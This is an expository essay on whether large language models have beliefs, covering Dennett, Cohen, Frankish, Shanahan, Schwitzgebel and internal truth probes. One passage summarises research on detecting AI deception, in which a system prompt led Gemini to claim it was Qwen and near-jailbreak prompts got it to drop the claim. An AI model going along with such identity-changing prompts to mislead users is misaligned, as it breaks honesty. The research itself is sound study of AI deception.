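# Belief, opinion and acceptance in language-using AI systems: Dennett, Cohen and Frankish

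## What is being asked, and of what kind of system

Philosophers use "belief", "opinion" and "acceptance" for different ways of taking something to be true. People believe many things they have never put into words. They can also hold an opinion about a sentence they barely understand, or accept a claim for the sake of argument while doubting it. The American philosopher Daniel Dennett and the British philosophers L. Jonathan Cohen and Keith Frankish each distinguished plain belief from one of these more deliberate states, with human beings in mind. The distinctions are also useful for thinking about large language models (LLMs), the neural networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, because LLMs produce sentences that would express any of these states if a person wrote them.

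In *What are large language models doing?*, Frankish (2024) describes asking ChatGPT 3.5 about the French novelist Honoré de Balzac. It told him that Balzac was married in Berdychiv, in Ukraine. Frankish then asked questions that relied on this fact indirectly. When he asked whether Balzac was in Rome on his wedding day, the chatbot said no, he was in Berdychiv, and it placed the bride there too. He also asked where Sally should go if Balzac is her favourite author and she wants to see the town where her favourite author married. The chatbot answered Berdychiv, though on another trial it answered Paris. The sentence about Balzac's marriage is an in-joke among philosophers, because Dennett took it from Chekhov's *Three Sisters* in the 1970s as an example of something he would bet on in a quiz without much conviction.

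Frankish thinks ChatGPT believes that Balzac was married in Berdychiv, because nobody could have predicted its run of answers without crediting it with that belief. He also thinks this state resembles an opinion in Dennett's sense, a commitment to the truth of a sentence, since it shows up only in what the chatbot says and may involve little understanding. It is harder to tell from the transcript whether ChatGPT accepts the proposition in Cohen's sense, which would mean having a policy of using it as a premise. The answer about Sally does use the marriage as a premise, but one inference is hardly a policy. Acceptance can also occur without belief. If a user asked for the outline of a novel in which Balzac marries in Paris, the chatbot could use that as a premise throughout the outline while still answering "Berdychiv" when asked directly where he was married.

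Frankish denies that the chatbot is asserting anything. He thinks it is making a move in a kind of language game and is not informing anyone of anything. Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue that words have literal meaning only when certain intentions are behind them, and that LLMs cannot plausibly have those intentions. If they are right, ChatGPT asserted nothing about Balzac, because its output had no literal meaning. Their argument applies less clearly to belief, which need not involve words. Someone could therefore attribute the belief to ChatGPT but not the assertion, or reject the whole list.

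### Attitudes, and two kinds of theory about them

Belief is one of the propositional attitudes, which are mental states directed at a proposition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives their general form as "S A that P", where S is a subject, A an attitude and P a proposition. For example, Ahmed hopes that Alpha Centauri hosts intelligent life, while someone else may fear the same thing. *Belief* (Mandelbaum and Ballarini, 2025) defines belief as the attitude of regarding something as true, a definition that leaves open what regarding something as true consists in. Attitudes affect behaviour in combination. Two people may both believe that it will rain soon, but whether they go out to fetch the washing depends on whether they have any outside and how they feel about getting wet. A belief on its own doesn't predict behaviour, so anyone who attributes beliefs to a chatbot also needs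 to explain what it wants.

In *True Believers*, Dennett describes two opposed views of what makes it true that someone has a particular belief. On one view, having a belief is like having a virus, because there is a fact inside the person that observers can only make educated guesses about. On the other, it is like having style or talent. We judge a pianist's talent by listening to her play, preferably more than one piece, rather than by examining her brain.

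Frankish calls theories of the virus kind deep and theories of the talent kind shallow. A deep theory takes a belief to be an inner state that represents how things are and that the system can draw on in reasoning. For the philosopher Jerry Fodor, the best-known deep theorist, such states resemble sentences, with parts that recombine. A shallow theory takes a belief to be a pattern in what the whole system is disposed to do, whatever the machinery. (Shevlin (2026), in *Three frameworks for AI mentality*, uses the same two words for something else. He sorts mental concepts by how far they depend on a particular mechanism, so that nausea comes out deep and belief fairly shallow.)

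The choice of theory changes what counts as evidence. Shevlin points out that, on Fodor's view, a system could behave just as a believer would and have no beliefs. Some deep theories require still more. According to one that Shevlin discusses, contrary evidence must put a believer in an unpleasant state that motivates them to do something about it, and he thinks LLMs are unlikely to pass that test. A shallow theorist would treat the answers about Rome, the bride and Sally as evidence, and would also have to count the trial that came out as Paris.

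Shallow theories can be demanding too, because a disposition covers many situations. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) reports experiments on nine open-weight models and separates the content of a belief (the prediction the model makes now) from its weight (how many new observations that prediction is worth). An ideal reasoner's belief would have the same weight however anyone asked about it. The experimenters told a model a rate, then asked it two questions that have the same correct answer by the rules of probability. Under one question, no amount of new evidence changed the model's answer, while under the other, the stated rate counted for about as much as 54 observations. On a shallow theory, responding to evidence is part of believing, so it is hard to credit the model with a single belief about the rate when its response to evidence depended on the question.

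Frankish adopts a shallow theory partly to give LLMs the benefit of the doubt, since it sets no conditions on their internal workings. This may help LLMs less than it seems to. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein examine both inner representations and dispositions to act. Millière and Buckner's survey of the field, *The Philosophy of Language Models* (2026), reports that Goldstein and Levinstein find strong evidence for the representations but are more doubtful about settled beliefs, because an LLM's answers shift with the prompt.

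### From predicting text to taking actions

An LLM starts out as a network that takes a stretch of text and estimates the probability of each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. Given "To be or not to", a good network gives "be" the highest probability. To write, the system picks a likely token, adds it to the text and runs the network on the result. Millière and Buckner describe two stages of training. In the first, pretraining, a program adjusts the network's weights (the numerical strengths of its connections) to improve its predictions of the next token in a collection of text that often runs to trillions of words. This produces a base model, which continues text plausibly but does not reliably answer a user. The second stage uses sample conversations and human rankings of replies to turn the base model into an assistant that follows instructions. "LLM" often refers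 to this assistant as well as to the bare network.

Millière and Buckner call it the redescription fallacy to conclude that an LLM believes nothing because it merely predicts words. The training objective shaped the system but does not fully describe what the system came to do, and the second stage of training has other objectives anyway. Shevlin similarly argues that a complete account of how the nervous system compares signals from warm and cold sensors in the skin would not show that nobody ever feels cold. Neither point proves that LLMs have beliefs, but together they mean that the answer depends on what the finished system does and contains.

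Two later additions matter for the more deliberate states. The most advanced LLMs now write a chain of thought, or reasoning text, before they answer. Each written step becomes part of the input for the next, so the model can solve problems that need many steps in sequence, which it cannot do in a single pass through the network. The text closely resembles a person's reasoning from explicit premises, but the resemblance may mislead. Millière and Buckner cite evidence that the logical validity of the written steps can have surprisingly little to do with whether the final answer is right.

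The other addition is tools. When an LLM is connected to a browser, a set of files or other software, its text can have effects outside the conversation. Engineers call the combination an agent. Frankish's ChatGPT could only tell Sally where to go. An agent with access to a booking site could buy the ticket, and if it happened to choose Paris that day, she would go to Paris. When Frankish writes that LLMs put their sentences to no further use, he is describing the chatbot, which leaves open how much of his argument applies to agents.

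### Who would the believer be?

The question "Does ChatGPT believe it?" is ambiguous because "ChatGPT" could name the trained weights, a running copy of them, a single conversation, or the character the system portrays.

Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, rejects the weights as the system that might hold beliefs, although they are a natural first candidate because whatever links Balzac to Berdychiv must be stored there between conversations. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, set out his reasons: a model in this sense is an abstract mathematical function, it does not change during a conversation as its instances do, and its behaviour varies too much between contexts for any coherent set of beliefs to fit it. Frankish's trials show the last problem on a small scale, since the same model produced both Berdychiv and Paris.

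In a footnote, Frankish takes the system to be a running copy of the model, meaning a physical machine with the weights loaded, because abstract objects do not cause anything. He allows that there might be a case for dividing systems more finely, by chat session. Identifying the system with a machine is difficult because companies may send one turn of a conversation to a server in New York and the next to one in Texas, and a single chip may handle many users' conversations at once.

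Chalmers argues that users deal with a virtual entity bound to the thread of a conversation, and he ascribes "quasi-beliefs" to it. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?* recounts his comparison with an online shopping cart, which a customer can put a book into even though it is spread over machines around the world. The philosopher Jonathan Birch disagrees. In a passage that Keeling and Street (2026) quote and dispute in *What's it like to be a chat?*, he imagines a patient who sees a different doctor at every visit. Full notes of the earlier visits do not make the new doctor the same person as the old one, and Birch thinks the same is true of a chatbot given a transcript. Keeling and Street reply that two copies of one LLM are exact functional duplicates, and that the patient would have little reason to complain if the second doctor duplicated the first, including the memories.

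Beckmann and Butlin add that an LLM carries forward more than the transcript, because it stores intermediate results for every token and uses them later. When researchers asked Claude, Anthropic's model, for a line to rhyme with one ending in "grab it", they found a representation of "rabbit" active before the line began. If the service switched to a different model halfway through a conversation, the new model could not use those stored results. It would have to process the transcript again and might produce a different rhyme. Beckmann and Butlin therefore count two minds in such a conversation, whereas Chalmers counts one thread.

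Another candidate is the character, which Keeling and Street hold has beliefs of its own. In their view, the user and the LLM sustain it together, much as the players of Dungeons & Dragons sustain a queen or a bard. Beckmann and Butlin tie characters to something inside the model. They took a conversation in which the model Qwen 3 32B had drifted into talking as if it were conscious, and altered the stored results for its own earlier turns without changing the text. When asked ten times who it was, the unaltered model always called itself a "ghost in the machine", and the altered one always called itself a language model. They describe the experiment as preliminary. They also cite work suggesting that a deep change of character can alter which claims a model internally marks as true, while playing a historical figure such as Darwin mostly does not. So a chatbot reading the part of Chekhov's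 doctor would presumably keep its own view of Balzac's wedding.

If the weights are the believer, the Berdychiv and Paris answers came from one inconsistent believer, whereas if each conversation is a believer, they came from two that disagreed. The choice also matters for judging dishonesty, since a speaker lies only by saying something that the same speaker does not believe. Anyone who wants to hold an AI system responsible, or to protect its welfare, needs to know which thing to blame or protect.

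Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested part of the question in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*. They had two LLMs reason about uncertain cases, such as whether a player in the party game Werewolf was the werewolf. For each case they collected five separate stretches of reasoning and asked repeatedly for a probability after each one. About half of the variation in the answers to a given case was associated with the preceding stretch of reasoning. Answers given after one stretch still helped to predict decisions made after another, so the shared weights matter a good deal, but answers from the same stretch generally predicted better. On this evidence it seems reasonable to attribute long-standing knowledge of the Balzac sort to the weights, and whatever the model has worked out during a conversation to that conversation. Beckmann and Butlin allow that there may be no single answer that suits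 every purpose.

### The three distinctions

Dennett (1991), in *Two Contrasts*, distinguishes belief, which animals also have, from opinion, a commitment to the truth of a sentence, which only language users can make. Cohen distinguishes belief from acceptance, a policy of using a proposition as a premise whether or not one believes it. Frankish distinguishes basic belief, which is implicit, graded and shared with animals, from superbelief, an explicit commitment to use a proposition as a premise, which he counts as a second kind of belief. Their notions of plain belief are not identical, but they are close enough to share a row.

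| State | Voluntary? | In degrees? | Needs language? | Link to action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain or basic belief | No, it forms by itself | Yes | No | Direct: together with desires it guides whatever one does |
| Opinion | Largely: one commits oneself | No, though the confidence behind it may vary | Yes | Mostly through what one says or bets |
| Acceptance | Yes, one adopts a policy | No | Normally, since premises need wording | Through reasoning from the premise |
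| Superbelief | Yes | No | Yes, typically inner speech | Through conscious reasoning, which basic beliefs and desires put into effect |

LLMs fit the language column badly. In people and animals, plain belief needs no words, and the other states come later, with speech. But any plain belief an LLM has (the top row) came from text, and a chatbot can show it only in text. So it is hard to tell from a transcript like the one about Balzac which row the chatbot's state belongs in.

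## Belief in Dennett's sense: a pattern that makes behaviour predictable

Dennett's theory of plain belief is one of the easiest for a chatbot to satisfy. The only test is whether crediting a system with beliefs helps anyone predict what it will do. The theory doesn't require a particular kind of brain, or any brain at all, and it counts even clams as having beliefs.

### Three ways to predict what something will do

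In *True Believers* (1981), Dennett describes three strategies of prediction, which he calls stances. The physical stance predicts what a thing will do from what it is made of, what is acting on it and the laws of physics. A cook who knows what happens to a pot left too long on the burner is using a simple version of this strategy. The design stance ignores the materials and assumes that a thing will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring by looking at its face, without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. If somebody pumps the clock full of liquid helium, the design stance fails and predicting what the clock will do requires the physical stance.

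Someone who takes the intentional stance towards a system treats it as a rational agent. They work out which beliefs it ought to have, given its situation, and which desires it ought to have, given its needs. They then predict that it will do whatever would further those desires if those beliefs were true. As a rule of thumb, Dennett credits a system with believing all the truths that matter to its interests and that its experience has made available. False beliefs need a special history, which consists mostly of true beliefs. For example, a man may believe something false because he rightly believes that Jones told him so, that Jones is clever and that Jones wasn't trying to deceive him.

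Such predictions are coarse. It may be easy to predict which side a politician will take in a speech, but nobody can predict the exact words. A chess position usually allows many legal moves, of which perhaps half a dozen are worth considering. Someone playing against a computer narrows down its likely moves by asking what it is trying to achieve and what it expects its opponent to do.

### The criterion, and the lectern

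So far this is only a handy technique, but Dennett also claims that to be a believer just is to be "a system whose behavior is reliably and voluminously predictable via the intentional strategy", with no further conditions.

Dennett raises an obvious problem himself. The lectern in his lecture room behaves as it would if it believed it was at the centre of the civilised world and wanted above all to stay there. He answers that everyone already knew the lectern would stay put and made up the beliefs and desires to fit, so the intentional stance gave them no new predictions. Frankish turns this into a rule of parsimony, on which we should take the stance only where it yields predictions that nobody could feasibly get from the physics or the design.

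Animals easily satisfy the criterion. People build better traps by thinking about what the animal knows and what it wants to avoid. This works for birds, fish and spiders, and even for a clam, which keeps its shell shut for as long as it believes there is danger. Dennett devoted a chapter, *Do Animals Have Beliefs?* (1995), to the question, and by the standard of *True Believers* they clearly do, even without language. The same standard threatens to count apple trees as believers, since gardeners in places with late storms should choose varieties that are cautious about concluding that spring has come. Dennett admits that his list is motley and that some of the entries are metaphors or worse, but he thinks that sorting the real believers from the things we merely treat as believers would be an endless job unless someone ended it by decree.

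This account can seem to make belief depend on the observer. Robert Nozick, an American philosopher, pressed this objection by imagining Martians so good at physics that they can predict every human movement without mentioning beliefs. They would see us as engineers see thermostats. Dennett replies that the Martians would miss a pattern that really exists. Suppose they predict exactly how a stockbroker's fingers will move as he phones in an order for 500 shares of General Motors. They could still fail to see that countless other movements, by other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. An ordinary person can also predict some things that the Martians could predict only with an enormous calculation. Someone who overhears Mrs Gardner on the telephone, asking for wine to be picked up on the way home with the boss, can predict that a car will stop in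 the drive within the hour and that two people will get out with a bottle.

This is Dennett's "mild realism". The patterns are objective, but they are incomplete and can be seen only by someone who uses the intentional stance. When people deceive themselves or seem to hold contradictory beliefs, the stance may not settle what they believe. Dennett thinks there is then no fact about exactly what they believe, whereas a stronger realist would insist that they have definite beliefs which the stance does not reveal. This matters a good deal for LLMs because they often contradict themselves.

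### How much a thermostat believes

Parsimony also limits what a belief can be about. It rules out saying that a thermostat believes the room is too cold, because nothing about the device is specific to rooms or temperatures. Wired to other equipment, it would control the water in a tank or the speed of a train. As Frankish puts it, the thermostat believes only that the something is too something.

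Dennett then imagines improving the thermostat. He gives it an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that someone can tell it how cold it is, and enough knowledge of geography to work out that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. He also lets it choose and buy its own fuel. Each addition reduces the number of other jobs the device could do without internal changes. It gradually becomes reasonable to say that the device has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in, though no single addition marks the point where belief begins.

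An LLM is hard to place in this series. The version of ChatGPT that Frankish questioned took in only text, so in one respect it had less contact with the world than a thermostat, which registers the temperature. But it had a vast number of connections between sentences. Dennett mentions the computer scientist John McCarthy's analogy with coded text. The longer the text, the less likely it is to have two unrelated decipherings. Similarly, it would be very hard to find a subject unrelated to Balzac or weddings that fitted everything a chatbot says about them, which is some reason to take its beliefs to be about Balzac.

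A more cautious reader could say that the chatbot has beliefs only about sentences. It would then believe that "Balzac was married in Berdychiv" is a good sentence to use in truthful replies, but would believe nothing about Balzac himself. Frankish suspects that the two descriptions would predict exactly the same replies. If so, on a shallow theory they describe the same pattern in two ways.

### The argument, and the Balzac conversation as its test

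Applied to LLMs, Dennett's criterion gives a short argument:

1. Any system whose behaviour is reliably and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance, and not feasibly predictable in other ways, has beliefs.
2. The behaviour of LLMs is predictable in just this way.
3. So LLMs have beliefs.

The conclusion that LLMs have beliefs follows from the premises, so anyone who rejects it must deny either that predictability is enough for belief or that LLMs are predictable enough.

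Frankish offers his conversation with ChatGPT 3.5 about Balzac as evidence of predictability. The conversation's exact date is unknown, but he presented an early version of the paper in May 2023, so the model is several generations old. He first argues that the other stances are of little use. The physical stance would require tracing the effects of a question through billions of parameters, which no one could do. From the design stance, we can predict that the chatbot will give a suitable reply, but not which one. Frankish compares this to dealing with a model trained on a language you can't read, where you could be confident that its replies would be appropriate but have no idea what they would be. To predict what a reply will say, you have to consider what the question means and what the system knows, and then you are taking the intentional stance.

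Besides the questions about Rome, the bride and Sally's trip, Frankish asked whether any famous authors had married in Berdychiv. ChatGPT named only Balzac. When he asked whether the town had any emotional significance for Balzac, it replied that it did, because it was where Balzac had married a woman he deeply loved. A database with an entry for "place of marriage" would not produce these answers. To predict them, you would have to credit ChatGPT with the belief that Balzac married in Berdychiv and some general knowledge of marriage, such as that people have to be present at their own weddings and tend to care where they took place. You still couldn't have predicted its exact words, but the same is true of a person. Frankish adds that we could credit the model with millions of other beliefs on the same grounds.

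As Frankish says, the experiment was informal. He held several such conversations with slightly different questions and printed one that he considered representative, and nobody wrote down predictions beforehand. He doesn't discuss a further difficulty, which is that the software feeds the whole conversation back to the model at every turn. Once ChatGPT had named Berdychiv in answer to his third question, a system that merely kept its replies consistent with the conversation so far would have given much the same later answers. On the trial that gave Paris, such a system would presumably have gone on to put the bride in Paris too. The later answers are therefore good evidence for a belief that lasted as long as the conversation, but weaker evidence that the model had the belief before Frankish asked.

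### Shanahan: belief and going to look

Murray Shanahan opposes the claim that predictability is enough for belief. In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), he imagines that Alice asks her friend Bob which country is south of Rwanda. Bob thinks it's Burundi. Since Bob is often wrong about such things, Alice also asks BOT, a simple chatbot, and gets the same answer. She might now say that Bob and BOT both knew. Shanahan accepts this remark as a figure of speech. People also say that their phone thinks it's in the car park, and nobody is misled.

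But Bob, unlike BOT, can look at a map, ask someone who has been there, or argue the matter out with Alice, and change his mind as a result. Shanahan holds that having beliefs about the world we share requires this general ability to update on evidence from that world, which BOT lacks. The bare network inside BOT is even further from belief, because it models only which words tend to follow which. Knowing that "Burundi" is a likely next word is not the same as knowing where Burundi is. Otherwise, he says, someone who knew that "little" follows "Twinkle, twinkle" would know that twinkle twinkle little, which makes no sense.

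A follower of Dennett could accept much of this. Rational agents respond to evidence, so a system that ignored it would soon stop being predictable as a rational agent. The dispute is then whether evidence that arrives as text is good enough. Goldstein and Levinstein discuss a related argument, based on the philosopher Grace Helton's claim that a believer must be able to revise a belief in response to strong counter-evidence. An LLM may seem unable to do this because its weights stay fixed after training, but they point out that a model also learns from its prompt. Earlier research found that this learning in many ways resembles Bayesian inference, the textbook method of adjusting confidence to evidence. At worst, Helton's condition would leave LLMs with beliefs that are active during a conversation but none that last beyond it.

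In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"* (2024), Shanahan says he never meant to claim that LLMs cannot have beliefs because they are just next-word predictors, as readers had thought, and he wishes he had been more careful. His point is that the word "belief" isn't always appropriate when an LLM says something, even where it would be if a person said the same. He thinks the word's original use is in situations where someone finds something out, for example by looking to see whether a pot is full of water. A simple chatbot can't go and look. He ranks systems by how close they come to this kind of situation: the bare network, the chatbot, models that take in images, models that can retrieve web pages or run code, and finally models that control a robot or an avatar. The need for caution about the word decreases at each step.

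This concession goes beyond the earlier paper. In 2022 Shanahan considered SayCan, a robot in which a language model proposes steps such as finding a sponge while a separate module judges which steps are possible. He concluded that we should be just as careful in describing embodied systems as disembodied ones. By his later standard, an agent that expects to find a function in a file, opens the file, sees that the function isn't there and changes its plan has done something quite like looking in the pot. His objection still counts against calling Frankish's ChatGPT a believer in the full sense, but it has much less force against the agents of 2026.

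### When the prompt changes the belief

The other premise, that LLMs are predictable enough, is open to doubt because what a model seems to believe depends heavily on the text it has just been given.

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) needed an account of belief for their work on detecting deception in AI models, because a researcher cannot label a statement as deceptive without knowing what the model believes. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, they adopt Dennett's criterion and count a system as having a belief to the extent that attributing the belief to it helps to predict its behaviour.

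In one experiment, Smith and colleagues gave Google's model Gemini a system prompt (the instructions that come before a conversation) saying that it was Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They had hoped for clear examples of a model lying about its identity. Instead, Gemini kept calling itself Qwen under questioning, and stopped only when they showed it convincing evidence that it couldn't be Qwen or used prompts close to a jailbreak (a trick for getting round a model's rules). The effect disappeared if the system prompt told Gemini to pretend to be Qwen or gave it a far less plausible identity. They also tried prompts from MASK, a test of honesty, including one that casts the model as a secret agent guarding documents under the White House. With that prompt, Gemini almost always went back to calling itself Gemini when a message told it that it could stop role-playing and asked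 it about itself. Smith and colleagues think that the Qwen prompt may really have changed what the model believed, but that the White House prompt probably just set up role-play.

They think such things make LLMs harder to interpret than animals. We know roughly what an animal wants, which is to feed, flee, fight or mate, so we can infer what it believes from what it does. It is much less clear what an LLM wants, if it wants anything. A chatbot also does nothing but talk. If a man tells you that the ice is safe but refuses to step on it, you trust his refusal over his words. If a chatbot contradicts itself, it has no other behaviour that could show which statement it believes. Smith and colleagues suggest studying agents, which have more chances to act against their words.

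This probably doesn't defeat the premise, but it limits what the premise can support. Anyone who has read the system prompt can predict well what Gemini will say about its identity by crediting it with the belief that it is Qwen. The belief also has the history that Dennett expects of a false one, since the model got it from a source it had some reason to trust. But while knowing where your neighbour believes she was born lets you predict what she will tell anyone who asks next week, knowing what Gemini said about itself in one conversation tells you much less about what it will say in the next, unless you also know what the next prompt contains. Many of the beliefs that make a chatbot predictable therefore seem to last only as long as a conversation, except for those that few prompts can shift.

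Smith and colleagues don't recommend giving up talk of belief. A programmer who notices that Gemini thinks a project uses one Python tool when it uses another can name the right one in the prompt and try again. The diagnosis takes no effort, and the correction often works.

### Belief with an asterisk

Some philosophers give the predictive pattern a new name so that they can discuss it without first deciding whether it is belief.

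Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, defends a shallow theory related to Dennett's, which he calls superficialism because only facts near the surface count. On this view, to believe that plaid dungarees are hideous is to be disposed to say so, to refuse to wear them, to think less of a friend's taste if the friend wears them, and so on. An alien with a completely different brain but the same dispositions would believe it too. Schwitzgebel argues that these dispositions are what we care about when we ask what people believe. If you are buying a friend a birthday present, for example, you want to know her view of plaid dungarees, not how her brain is wired.

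His surface includes more than Dennett's, however. It takes in conscious experience, such as a feeling of revulsion at the sight of the dungarees. This makes it hard to say whether any AI system believes anything, because he expects experts to disagree about AI consciousness for a long time. He therefore introduces belief\*, with an asterisk, which requires only the behavioural part. An LLM believes\* something if it

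- consistently says it when asked directly,
- often brings it in where it is relevant to something else,
- rarely denies it or claims not to know,
- commonly draws the obvious conclusions from it and from its other beliefs\*, and
- keeps all this up unless it meets evidence to the contrary.

Schwitzgebel thinks most of what LLMs said in early 2025 failed this test. ChatGPT 4.5 sometimes preferred waffles to eggs, sometimes preferred eggs to waffles, and sometimes wouldn't choose. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It said iron and gave iron the atomic number 27, then listed iron as number 26, and finally answered cobalt, which is the element with number 27. Newer models may do better on manganese, where there is a right answer to learn. The waffle question is a better test, because only a settled attitude would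 keep the answers the same. Schwitzgebel does grant the models of 2025 belief\* about widely shared knowledge, such as that Paris is the capital of France, because they were already stable enough there. He draws no sharp line between the two kinds of case and thinks none is possible.

Schwitzgebel concedes that LLMs have beliefs\* about only some things, and that in our present language even an ideal believer\* with no conscious experience would be at best an in-between case of a believer. But he predicts that people will come to drop the asterisk. Suppose that a nursing robot knows where a patient's pills are, and that someone moves them while it is away. It goes to the old drawer, finds nothing and asks whether anybody has moved the pills. Everyone will say that it thought they were in the drawer, and he expects that in time this will simply be what "thought" means. Someone who denies that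 robots believe anything today could agree with this prediction, since it is about how English will change.

Chalmers uses "quasi-belief" for a similar purpose. A system quasi-believes something if its behaviour can be interpreted, under a suitable scheme, as that of a believer. Followers of Dennett define belief itself this way, but Chalmers uses the definition only for his new term and leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs. Quasi-beliefs can still explain behaviour. For example, if a model quasi-wants to be as helpful as it can and quasi-believes that a certain solution would be the most helpful, it will normally give that solution. Chalmers isn't much troubled by inconsistency, because he thinks that models are consistent over a large enough core of topics and just lack quasi-beliefs where they are inconsistent. This partly answers the worry about changeable prompts, but it doesn't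 address whether predictability is enough for belief.

Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that, on this view, ELIZA, a 1960s program that turned its users' remarks back into questions, could count as quasi-desiring to know more about those users. Congdon feels that an LLM differs from ELIZA in more than degree, and thinks that philosophers must eventually find out whether it has beliefs or only quasi-beliefs. Dennett would presumably have put ELIZA somewhere near the thermostat. He thought that thermostats differ from more sophisticated systems only in degree, but that such differences could be enormous.

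### Names that nobody had used before

Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, argue for real beliefs, desires and intentions in LLMs. The opposing view, which they call bibliotechnism and develop from the work of the psychologist Alison Gopnik, is that an LLM is a technology for passing on what people have written, like a library or a photocopier. A photocopied page about Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare only because the biographer who wrote the original was referring to him. They think this view can account for most of what LLMs produce, including entirely new sentences. The words come from human text, and the model is sensitive to whether that text makes sense, since a model trained on gibberish would produce gibberish.

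New names are harder to explain in this way. In one task, GPT-4 was asked to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name for that person, and state true facts under the new name. It described "Marion Starlight", who was born in the eighteenth century, joined the Committee of Public Safety during the French Revolution and was executed in the Thermidorian Reaction. This seems to be Robespierre. Presumably nobody had ever called him Marion Starlight, so the name can't have inherited its reference from earlier uses. In a second task, the model draws a new picture out of typed characters and names its parts, which did not exist until the model made them. The simple explanation is that the model intends the name to stand for Robespierre, or for that part of the picture, and this also lets us predict how it would answer further questions about them.

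A defender of the library view could look for human intentions elsewhere, and Lederman and Mahowald consider four places. The intentions might come from the people who rated the model's replies during training, but models without that training would probably manage the task as well. They might come from the model's makers, just as a thermometer can show a temperature nobody has ever thought of. But then the same network would produce meaningful names if one team built it as a chatbot, and meaningless ones if another team built it to measure how probable sentences are. They might come from the user, but a randomly generated prompt with the same wording would get the same sort of reply. Finally, they might come from the reader, which Lederman and Mahowald consider the library view's best option. But a reader could also make sense of a sentence that the wind had blown into the sand.

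Their conclusion depends on interpretationism, the family of theories that includes Dennett's. If beliefs and intentions explain this kind of behaviour well, then on an interpretationist theory the behaviour is direct evidence that the model has them. They argue, without claiming to have proved the theory, that anyone who gives it some probability of being true should become more confident that LLMs have beliefs. The increase may be small. Suppose you give interpretationism a probability of 0.3, and on that theory the new names raise the probability of LLM belief from 0.5 to 0.7. If they make no difference on any other theory, your overall confidence rises by 0.3 × 0.2, or 0.06.

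It is also uncertain whether GPT-4 had Robespierre in mind. It might have produced facts that happened to fit him without having settled on anyone. One could test this by stopping the conversation after the first fact or two and asking in many separate copies of it who Marion Starlight was. If the answers named different people, it would seem premature to attribute an intention to GPT-4. Lederman and Mahowald allow for such results. They say that establishing how reliably models can do these tasks would take much more work, and they assume success for the sake of the argument.

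## Belief as an inner state: what tests inside the models show

Dennett's criterion lets us decide whether a chatbot believes something by watching what it says and does. A deep theorist also needs to know about the chatbot's internal states. On a deep theory, a chatbot believes that Balzac was married in Berdychiv only if some internal state both represents the wedding as having taken place there and helps to produce the chatbot's answers.

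A model could pass either test and fail the other. A program could answer every question by looking up a separate stored reply. If somebody had chosen the replies well, you could predict them by crediting the program with the belief about Balzac, but no single state would lie behind the answers about Rome, the bride and Sally. A chatbot, on the other hand, might represent the wedding correctly and still say "Paris" to any user who seemed to be hoping for that answer. Crediting it with the belief would then be little help in predicting its answers.

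Psychologists mostly have to infer people's beliefs from behaviour. If you let someone choose between a dollar if it rains and a dollar if it snows, her choice shows which she thinks more likely. Herrmann and Levinstein (2025), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, argue that an LLM's behaviour is harder to use as evidence of belief, but its inner workings are easier to examine. An LLM can't receive the dollar and may not want it, but researchers can read every number in the network, change any of them, and rerun it from exactly the same point. Herrmann and Levinstein therefore propose looking inside the model for a mechanism that marks sentences as true or false and that the model uses to work out what to write.

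### What a probe finds

As an LLM processes a sentence, each layer produces a long list of numbers for each token, called its activations. To look for information about truth in them, researchers collect the activations for many sentences they know to be true or false. They then train a small separate program, called a probe, to tell the true sentences from the false ones using only the activations.

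The most common kind is a linear probe. It multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds up the results to get a score z, and turns the score into a probability with the formula 1/(1 + e^−z). Suppose there were only two activations, 1.5 and 1, with weights 2 and −1. The score would be 3 − 1 = 2, and the probe would assign a probability of about 0.88 that the sentence is true. Real models have thousands of activations per token. The learned weights define a direction in the space of possible activations, which researchers call a truth direction.

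A successful probe shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate this with Othello-GPT, a language model trained on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without the rules or a description of the board. Probes classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty from the model's activations, with an error rate of 1.7%. But perhaps the activations recorded only the moves, and the probe had learned enough about Othello during its own training to work out the board from them. In that case, the model itself would have no representation of the board.

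The researchers ruled this out by changing the activations to encode a different board. The model's predicted moves changed to fit the new board, so it must have been using the representation. Later work suggests that the model predicts moves using thousands of narrow rules rather than a few general principles, but these rules also start from the position on the board.

This kind of test is harder to run for truth. If you change the representation of "people" from plural to singular, the model should continue with "is" instead of "are". Nobody can say as exactly what a model should do when it stops marking a sentence as true, because that depends on the rest of its internal state. As Herrmann and Levinstein point out, true beliefs would help a system whether its goal was to inform us or to deceive us, but it would write different things in each case.

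### Four conditions for a belief-like state

Herrmann and Levinstein set four conditions for belief: accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use. Each is a matter of degree, and the better an inner state meets them, the more useful it is to think of it as a belief.

Accuracy means that the state should mostly match the truth on subjects where the model ought to know it. If true beliefs don't help explain why LLMs do so well, there is little reason to attribute beliefs to them. Early probes by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell seemed to meet this condition, but Azaria and Mitchell had used only sentences without "not", such as "Penguins can fly". When Levinstein and Herrmann added negated sentences to a set of common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60%, about as good as guessing. It stayed low even when the probes were trained on some negated sentences.

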